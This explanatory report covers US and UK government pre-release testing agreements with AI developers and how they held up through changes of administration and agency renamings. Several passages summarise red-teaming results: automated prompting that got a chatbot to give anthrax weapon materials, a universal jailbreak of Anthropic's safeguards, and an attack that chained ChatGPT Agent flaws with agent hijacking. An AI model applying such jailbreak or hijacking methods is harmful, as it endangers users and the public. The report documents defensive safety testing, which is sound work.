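# Government pre-deployment testing agreements with AI companies through changes of administration

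## Government testing of unreleased models, and the changes of government since 2024

In pre-deployment testing, outside testers examine an AI model before its developer releases it. In the United States and Britain, some of these testers work for the government, and companies give them access voluntarily. The government testers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and look mainly for abilities that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon.

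Britain began testing unreleased AI models in the months before February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, and the first American agreements followed that August. Since then Britain has changed its prime minister twice and the United States its president once. Both governments have also renamed their testing bodies, the American one twice. The arrangements depend on cooperation, and each of these changes gave companies and officials an opportunity to end it.

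### What testers do with an unreleased model

Britain's AI Security Institute described its testing methods in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The method that takes the fewest resources is a large set of questions that software puts to the model. A second language model marks the answers against schemes written by specialists, and the testers check its marking against human scores. A model that can answer questions about an attack may not be able to carry one out, so testers also connect the model to software tools and let it act. A common task is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model themselves, which is called red teaming. Human trials, which are slower still, compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with an ordinary tool such as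 internet search.

Some of this work measures what a model can do, and some measures how hard it is to get the model to do things it should refuse. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, describes a test of the second kind. Four experts in London asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

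To measure what a model can do, testers usually need a version with some or all of its refusals and filters removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. American developers frequently supply one, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which NIST, the US standards agency, issued in May 2026. The British testers also want to train the model further on particular tasks and talk regularly with the company's evaluation staff.

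All this takes time, and the testing window, the days between the testers' first access and the release, limits what they can learn. The AI Security Institute planned in 2024 for three levels of effort:

| Level | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Some manual work, new attack strategies, limited expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
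| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes human trials | Several weeks |

The institute called these levels a work in progress, but going by them, a company that allows five days in effect limits testers to the automated tests and leaves them little time to write up the results. To save time, the testers design their experiments and outline their report before the model arrives. They have also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model. That would relieve the time pressure, but it would be unclear how far the results apply to the version released to the public.

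A completed test does not certify that a model is safe, and the company still decides whether to release it. The British institute thought the science was too immature for certification, and techUK (2024), a trade association, described the results as early warnings from a body that is not a regulator.

### Why governments want early access, and why companies give it

Governments want to test models before release mainly so that companies can repair any weaknesses while few outsiders can exploit them. Early access also gives officials some warning. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. The institute released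 its findings six days after the announcement. Such findings go to national security agencies as well as developers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) factsheet. Testing also continues after release, since updates and new tools can change what a model can do.

The companies' reasons are less obvious, because an unreleased model is a commercial secret and supporting testers takes staff time. OpenAI and Anthropic both explained their reasons on 12 September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that governments have expertise in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and threat modelling that helps the company find weaknesses. American and British testers had tried several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block harmful requests, some of them before the release of Claude Opus 4 and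 4.1. They found, among other things, a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response instead of patching the single fault.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more concrete case. American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Each flaw seemed harmless on its own, but the testers combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. The attack let an intruder control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The case is better evidence for government testing in general than for testing before release, because the testers had early access but did their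 red teaming on the released version.

These are the companies' own accounts, and neither mentions a finding that delayed a release. The British testers confirmed the depth of access in the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Testing also makes a company's safety claims more credible, because someone without a stake in the product has checked them. But a company can weigh all of these benefits again with every new model, and in Britain the testers have no legal power to insist, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

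### The testing bodies and the companies

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST formally established it in February 2024, after President Biden's executive order on AI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

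The UK institute, or AISI, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it was renamed the AI Security Institute. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government backing, against about $10 million for the US center that year. The British figure probably covers several years, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is large even allowing for that. The two bodies have worked together since signing a partnership agreement in April 2024. Late that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

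Five companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both signed a memorandum of understanding with the US center in August 2024, that is, a written statement of intended cooperation which a court would not usually enforce. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, Microsoft, and Elon Musk's company xAI reached agreements with the center in May 2026. (Musk's company had become SpaceXAI by October, when he promised yet another name, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.)

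British relations with some of these firms are older. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. It added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its partnership with Microsoft dates from 5 May 2026, the same day as the American announcement.

### Three kinds of transition

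The clearest case of a new government inheriting testing agreements is the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025. Less than five months earlier, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* had presented the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic as building on President Biden's executive order and on promises that companies had made to his administration.

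The testing body's leadership can change without a change of government. In May 2026 Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI officer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, was the UK institute's interim director. By the end of November it had two directors, who are named on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Where companies share models out of goodwill, losing a director they know may matter more than it would at a regulator.

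In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported on a draft announcement that left the body with largely the same responsibilities. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* also described the core mission as continuing under a new name. Testing has broadly continued, but the center's current duties also include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which was not in NIST's 2024 description of the institute.

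A center's name can also change without a matching change in its mandate. When the center became CAISSI, the main sentence of its mandate stayed the same as in a NIST presentation (2025), except that "SI" replaced "AI".

The main events run as follows:

- **November 2023:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces the UK institute at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.
- **July 2024:** Labour wins the British general election, and Keir Starmer replaces Sunak.
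- **29 August 2024:** NIST announces the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **20 January 2025:** Donald Trump succeeds Joe Biden as president.
- **14 February 2025:** The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **5 May 2026:** NIST announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **20 July 2026:** Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer as prime minister.
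- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI.

Burnham took office as UK prime minister on a Monday (AsiaOne, *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns*, 2026), having replaced Starmer as Labour leader the Friday before (Lawless, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026). The change of government left Labour in power.

The center was probably renamed CAISSI in October 2026 or the last days of September. On 29 September, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*), and the center's new name appears in a FedScoop article from 28 October (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Anyone searching for the center's work should try all three of its names, particularly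 as some federal agencies were still using "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### What it means for an agreement to survive

An agreement formally survives if it, or a replacement that both sides accepted, is still in force. The August 2024 memoranda seem to have survived in this sense, because NIST said in May 2026 that its earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary. Access in practice is a separate matter, and means that testers receive new models before release, with enough time and permissions to test them.

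An agreement can stay in force while access shrinks. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that Washington had dropped its request. Nobody had to cancel an agreement to interrupt access, so a check on whether the agreements were still in force could have missed the episode. Smaller losses of access are even harder to see. A company might shorten the testing window, or supply only the version with full safeguards, and still describe itself as a partner.

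Governments can also keep their access to models while telling the public little about the testing. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but NIST's announcement named none of the models and gave no results. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The UK institute publishes more, but it also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

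Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and a company that knew the test questions could prepare its model for them. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an arrangement survived a change of government, because a testing body that has lost its access may publish as little as one that is busy with confidential work.

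## What the agreements promise and how far they bind

No full text of any of the American agreements appears to be public, so outsiders know the terms only from press releases and from remarks by officials and companies. Britain has published three memoranda with AI companies, but they deal mostly with other subjects, such as the use of AI in public services, and none promises access to a model before its release.

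### The August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic

According to NIST, both memoranda set up a framework for the US AI Safety Institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the UK institute.

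NIST made clear that access comes before release but was vague about almost everything else. It described a framework for receiving models, which is weaker than a duty to hand over each one, and it did not define a "major" model. The term probably covers a new flagship but may not cover a cheaper version, or an update that makes an existing model better at using software tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not limit the testing to major models when he described the deal as "pre-release testing of our future models", in a post quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. However, his post is a public comment and not a term of the agreement.

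The memoranda went further than the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies had already made, because they let the government review the models, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* points out. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include all the frontier companies.

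### The May 2026 agreements

When the center, by then called CAISI, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST gave more detail about how the testing would work. The center can evaluate models before and after their public release and do related research. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and negotiators drafted them to be flexible so that testers could respond quickly to advances in AI. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists whom the center convenes from several agencies.

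NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, but the agreements may not require this. If they don't, a company could stop without breaking any promise.

The agreements' flexible wording can cover kinds of models or tests that nobody foresaw in May 2026, which saves the two sides from negotiating again. But it may also allow a company to offer a shorter testing window without breaching the agreement.

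The stated purpose also changed. In 2024 NIST presented the memoranda as safety research. In 2026 it cited national security, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of international competition in AI. It also left out the UK institute, which it had named in 2024 as a partner in giving feedback. The omission is weak evidence of a break between the two bodies, because they jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, two months later.

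Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's own agreement. Microsoft and NIST would build shared datasets and procedures and develop better methods for adversarial testing, in which testers look for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse a system. Microsoft mentioned testing its frontier models but not when the testers would receive them, so the promise of access before release rests on NIST's announcement.

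OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign new agreements that day, but their old ones had changed. A spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), which confirms that they are memoranda of understanding. Officials have not said publicly what legal form the three newer agreements take. They are probably memoranda too, since NIST said that they build on the earlier partnerships.

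By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first produced an error message and later led to the center's general site. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why the center had removed documentation about the testing agreements. Removing the page didn't cancel the agreements, but the page had been the main public evidence of their terms.

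### What nobody outside can know without the texts

Several terms that matter in a change of government are missing from every official description of the American agreements:

- **Duration:** The agreements may run indefinitely or may have an end date. An agreement with an end date could expire during a transition simply because new officials had not got round to renewing it.
- **Notice to end:** Either side may be able to leave at once, or may have to warn the other first. A notice period would give a new administration time to reconsider, and would give testers time to finish work on a model they already had.
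- **Length of the testing window:** Access "prior to" release could mean two months or two days, and a company would honor the wording either way.
- **Rights to publish:** The Congressional Research Service found no provision for public transparency. That still leaves open whether the center may publish its results if it wishes, and whether the company can stop it.
- **A change of name:** NIST has not said whether the government's party to each agreement is the center, NIST itself or the Commerce Department.

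The question of which government body is the party to an agreement became relevant again when CAISI was renamed CAISSI. If the party is NIST or the department, renaming a unit inside it should change little. If an agreement names only the center, lawyers would want a clause covering successor bodies. The updated memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic presumably dealt with the first change of name, in June 2025, but they predate the second. Nobody seems to have challenged an agreement on this ground, and a company would gain little by challenging a memorandum, since it can leave anyway.

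It is also unclear whether other documents supplement the memoranda. A company that hands over an unreleased model would normally want a confidentiality agreement, and such an agreement can bind both sides even if the memorandum does not.

### How each legal form fares when a government changes

TechRepublic described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, though only the texts could confirm this. A memorandum does not end automatically when the government changes, but new officials are not obliged to continue it. They can renegotiate it, as the Trump administration did, or stop using it, and the company would normally have no claim in court. The company can do the same when its next model is ready. In practice, a memorandum lasts as long as both sides want to cooperate, although a written text gives new officials an existing arrangement to continue.

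A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, has a firmer basis. The statute printed in GovInfo's *Cooperative research and development agreements* lets federal agencies authorize their laboratory directors to make such agreements with outside partners, and the two sides then share resources for research. CRADAs appeal to AI companies mainly because they protect company data. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 15, §3710a*, the government must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a partner, and protection can last for up to five years. Agencies must also keep records of all CRADAs.

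Because these rules come from a statute, a new commerce secretary cannot drop them by changing policy. A company worried about how the next administration might treat its secrets therefore gets more reassurance from a CRADA than from a memorandum. The statute protects what the company has already shared but does not require the company to share its next model, so any promise of future access would have to be in the agreement itself. These agreements also commonly let either party withdraw after giving notice.

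The center has also used a CRADA for joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organizations. NIST named the legal form in the headline of that announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, but not for the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This suggests that the company agreements take a different form, but a press release is weak evidence on a legal point.

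None of the announced testing arrangements in either country is an ordinary contract, which would bind both sides, usually in exchange for payment. A new government would inherit such a contract because the state is the party to it. The US government can generally end its contracts for its own convenience, so an administration that disliked testing could still get out, perhaps at some cost. The company would find it harder to leave.

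Of these forms, only a statute could require testing from a company that had not agreed to it, and a statute stays in force until the legislature changes it. A hostile government could still withhold funding from the testers or decline to enforce the law. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could cite only proposed legislation. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set out frameworks for transparency and security testing.

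#### Executive orders and political promises

An executive order lets a president direct government agencies without Congress. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, in consultation with NIST's director. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

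The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer could allow three days and still meet its terms. But the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, so the total time before public release could exceed a month.

The order is more specific about what companies get in return than NIST's announcements are. It makes the access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. But the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, and its testing provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House withheld the testing metrics and starting date when it finalized its unpublished framework in August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

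President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office, but the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted it. Their lack of legal force may have helped them survive, since the companies' cooperation had never legally depended on the order.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made the White House a looser promise by signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment focuses on independent audits and companies' internal controls. Courts cannot enforce a morally binding promise, and audits are different from giving models to government testers, so this accord would be a poor substitute if the testing agreements lapsed.

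### The British texts

British arrangements began with a political declaration. According to TechRepublic, governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 accepted a role in safety testing the next generation of AI models. The declaration was not an agreement with any particular company, so the UK institute still had to arrange access with each developer. It had done so with Anthropic by mid-2024. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

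The published memoranda came later. The British party to them is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the institute.

Anthropic and the department signed their memorandum on 13 February 2025, the day before the institute took its present name. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides undertake to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute. The text contains no promise of access to models before or after release. Most of it concerns public services, scientific research and the economy.

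The wording agreed with OpenAI in July 2025 is more tentative. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation on security risks "may include" expanding the company's partnership with the institute and adding "a new technical information sharing programme". Information about a model can help testers, but this memorandum doesn't promise access to the model itself either.

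Google DeepMind made the strongest commitment of the three. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The words "before release" do not appear, so the commitment would cover access on launch day as well as early access to an unreleased model.

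This memorandum is also the only one of the three with a fixed term. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028, some months before the latest date for the next British general election. The parties are Google LLC and the secretary of state, acting on behalf of the Crown. Liz Kendall signed as the holder of that office, so neither a new minister nor another change in the institute's name would change the parties. The memorandum has no clause on ending the arrangement early, but because it is not legally binding, either side could stop taking part.

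All three memoranda are voluntary, and all three leave room for separate binding agreements. They are also separate from bids for government work. Under the Google DeepMind text, for example, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitive processes. This makes it harder to portray the access as a condition of winning a public contract, but the department also gives up one way of rewarding a company that cooperates.

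On the day it published the Google DeepMind memorandum, Britain announced a second one, between the company and the AI Security Institute itself. It covers research, including ways to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data and ideas and joint publications. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, also list access to its proprietary models, which could be unreleased or already on sale. They write that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The testing thus began two years before either memorandum, and its terms do not seem to be public.

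The same is true of the other two companies. The AI Security Institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and in September 2025 it said that both had given it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. Neither company's memorandum promises such access, so judging by the memoranda alone would have meant underestimating British access in 2025.

Britain's May 2026 agreement with Microsoft is harder to classify. Microsoft calls it an agreement, while the AI Security Institute calls it a partnership. The institute's notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, describes research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. Neither side mentions access before release.

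The table sets the arrangements side by side. For the American agreements with companies, the entries on access rest on official descriptions.

| Party | Date | Form | Promise of pre-release access | Full text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | Memoranda | Yes, for "major new models" | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, updated | By May 2026 | Memoranda | Yes; length of access unknown | No |
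| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | "Agreements"; probably memoranda | Yes; length of access unknown | No |
| Developers that choose to take part under Executive Order 14409 | Order June 2026; framework August 2026 | Executive order and voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, if the developer takes part | Order yes, framework no |
| **Britain** | | | | |
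| Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | Political declaration | A general role in testing; no agreement with a particular company | Yes |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Memorandum | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Memorandum | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, with DSIT | December 2025 | Memorandum, 36 months | "Priority technical access", without "before release" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, with the UK institute | December 2025 | Research memorandum | Access to proprietary models; timing not stated | Apparently not |
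| Microsoft | May 2026 | "Agreement" or "partnership" | None announced | Apparently not |

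## How to check from public evidence whether access continued

Most of the agreements are either secret or vague about access, so anyone who wants to know whether government testers kept receiving new models has to work it out from company documents, official announcements and press reports. Five questions, taken in order, cover most of what matters:

1. Is an agreement in force?
2. Did testers receive each major model before its release?
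3. How long did they have it, and how deep was their access?
4. Did their findings reach the company, and did the company change anything?
5. Did anyone publish results?

The order is useful because a good answer to one question can hide a bad answer to the next.

### Which sources answer which question

The best evidence of an agreement is an official announcement or, in Britain, a published memorandum. An announcement shows that the agreement existed on the day it appeared, but not that it still exists. A missing announcement doesn't show that the agreement has ended either, since NIST's agreements of May 2026 continued after the web page about them disappeared. Companies' general statements are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that the company has worked with both the US center and the UK institute on testing, but it names no models and gives no dates, so the statement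 would still be true if the testing had stopped a year ago.

The best way to check whether testers received each major model is to list the releases and decide which are major before looking up who tested them. Deciding afterward makes it easy to dismiss an untested model as minor. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) summarizes the company's models and points to their system cards. Version numbers are a poor guide to importance. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) that the model did not advance the capability frontier, because the Opus and Mythos models could do more, although its number suggests a big step. GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose number suggests a small update, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability, according to the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card. Missing GPT-5.4 Thinking would therefore have been a more serious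 gap in government testing than missing Claude Sonnet 5.

For an individual release, the best source is usually the system card's section on third-party or external testing. But the company writes the card and decides whether to mention government testers. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant". Another company said it has outside evaluators but preferred not to name them.

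If a system card names no government tester, there may have been no test, or the company may have chosen not to mention one or not been free to. Testers may also have received the model only after its release. The omission alone doesn't show whether access continued, but it is a reason to check other sources, such as the testing body's own website.

Dates need checking too. One web copy of OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the models came out. OpenAI (2025) gives the right date, 16 April 2025, on another page. Relying on the wrong date would place the testing under President Biden instead of President Trump.

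The length and depth of access are the hardest to establish. The relevant facts are how many days testers had, whether they had a model with reduced safeguards, and whether they could read the model's written reasoning. Without these facts, outsiders have to guess. After Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the UK institute had probably had very shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. It contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The guess is plausible because companies like to advertise generous access, but it depends entirely on an assumption about what Anthropic would have chosen to mention.

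Most evidence that testing changed something comes from the companies, which have more reason to publicize problems they fixed than to mention warnings they set aside. Their accounts are more credible if the testing body confirms them, particularly if it adds details of its own.

Publications are easy to check, but they can mislead readers about whether access continued. The AI Security Institute's entries for May and June 2026 include a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, and an agreement with its Australian counterpart. These show that the institute was active, but it could have produced both without early access to any company's model. The US center could keep testing after a 2026 order to stop publishing, so a lack of new results on its website is weak evidence that access ended.

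### The joint reports of late 2024

The fullest public record of government testing before release probably dates from the last months of the Biden administration. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released it, and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. In both cases, they had given the company their findings before release.

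NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate but complementary tests by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes in biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. Both institutes compared the new model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview to see how much it added to what people could already use.

In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two bodies were then called, describe how they used their time. Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks and reviewed the results by hand, looking for faults in the setup that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and software environments, ran the full set of tasks, and wrote up the findings.

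OpenAI gave US AISI and UK AISI an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. After the first full run, the two institutes went back to the practice tasks to reduce these errors, then ran everything again. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one, which may be why the institutes did not test safeguards in this exercise.

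According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also helped with the cyber tests, partly by reading transcripts of the model's attempts. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

The table gives the main scores, with the best result from the comparison models beside each.

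| Test | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 46% (36% in NIST's summary) | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
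| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. In the American cyber test, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. O1's result was more interesting because the model solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could.

The American testers gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Without extra tools, it did significantly worse than human experts in every category except the one that involved reading tables. With bioinformatics tools, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute withheld its biology findings for both models, so even these reports were incomplete.

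The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and got past Claude's safeguards in most cases. The British testers also used private techniques and could routinely get past the safeguards.

The technical reports are also worth reading alongside the summaries, because their scores can differ. NIST's summary puts o1 at 36% on apprentice-level cyber tasks, well below the best comparison model, while the technical report puts it at 46%, level with that model. The lower figure is identical to Claude's score in the earlier summary, so someone may have copied it by mistake.

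Scores from the two reports are not directly comparable either. In November, upgraded Claude scored 57% on the test of improving a machine-learning model. In December, it was one of the comparison models, none of which scored above 49%. The testers had presumably changed something in the setup, so a reader comparing scores across reports could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

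The companies' own documents confirm that both tests took place. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that the government evaluations were "not included in this report", so someone who read only the card would learn that the tests had happened but not what they found.

Even the two technical reports give the length of access only as "a limited period", without the number of days. It is also unclear whether the testers could read o1's reasoning. The report on Claude says a model's output usually starts with a "chain of thought", the written reasoning that precedes an action, but the matching passage in the o1 report leaves this out. The omission may mean that OpenAI kept the reasoning hidden, or it may just be an edit.

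Both reports carry the usual warning that the results are not a verdict on whether the model is safe to release.

### The first releases after January 2025

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after Trump took office. The *o3-mini System Card* (2025) describes several kinds of outside testing, including a jailbreaking challenge with the company Gray Swan, but names no government tester.

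The o3-mini system card alone can't show whether governments tested the model, so its date isn't enough to conclude that the new administration had interrupted the testing. o3-mini was a smaller and faster model, and may not have counted as a "major" one under the memorandum. But OpenAI rated it as its first model to reach "Medium" risk for autonomy, so governments would have had some reason to test it.

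Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that both government bodies tested the model before release, under voluntary memoranda. The tests covered the areas in Anthropic's safety policy, namely cybersecurity, autonomous capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic also gave both bodies its own report on the model's capabilities and asked for feedback.

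Anthropic drew on the government's findings when it decided which safeguards the model needed. It chose its second level, ASL-2, and warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic didn't say whether it would have decided differently without the findings.

This card is not conclusive evidence that access continued after the change of administration. It gives no dates for the testing, so the American work could have taken place partly or wholly before 20 January. Anthropic tested six versions of the model during development and did not specify which ones the governments received. It also attributed the British testing to a memorandum, but the one it had signed with Britain that month does not promise access. Another, unpublished text may cover the testing.

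OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* is better evidence because the company released these models on 16 April 2025, almost three months into the new administration. OpenAI gave the US AI Safety Institute early access to test cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute's task also covered chemical and autonomous capabilities and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI says the versions it shared included the final launch candidates as well as earlier ones, so some of the US access almost certainly came after the change of president.

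The same card gives much more detail about private testers. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI could cause catastrophes, tested the two models for 15 days. OpenAI summarized METR's findings at length, as well as those of two other outside testers, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI didn't report the government bodies' results or how many days they had, so readers can confirm that those bodies had early access but can't tell whether they had enough time.

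### What testers found and fixed in 2025

The best evidence about access around the US center's renaming in June 2025 is two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September. They cover Claude Opus 4, which came out shortly before the renaming, and Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out after it. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, dates the accounts to 6 October instead.

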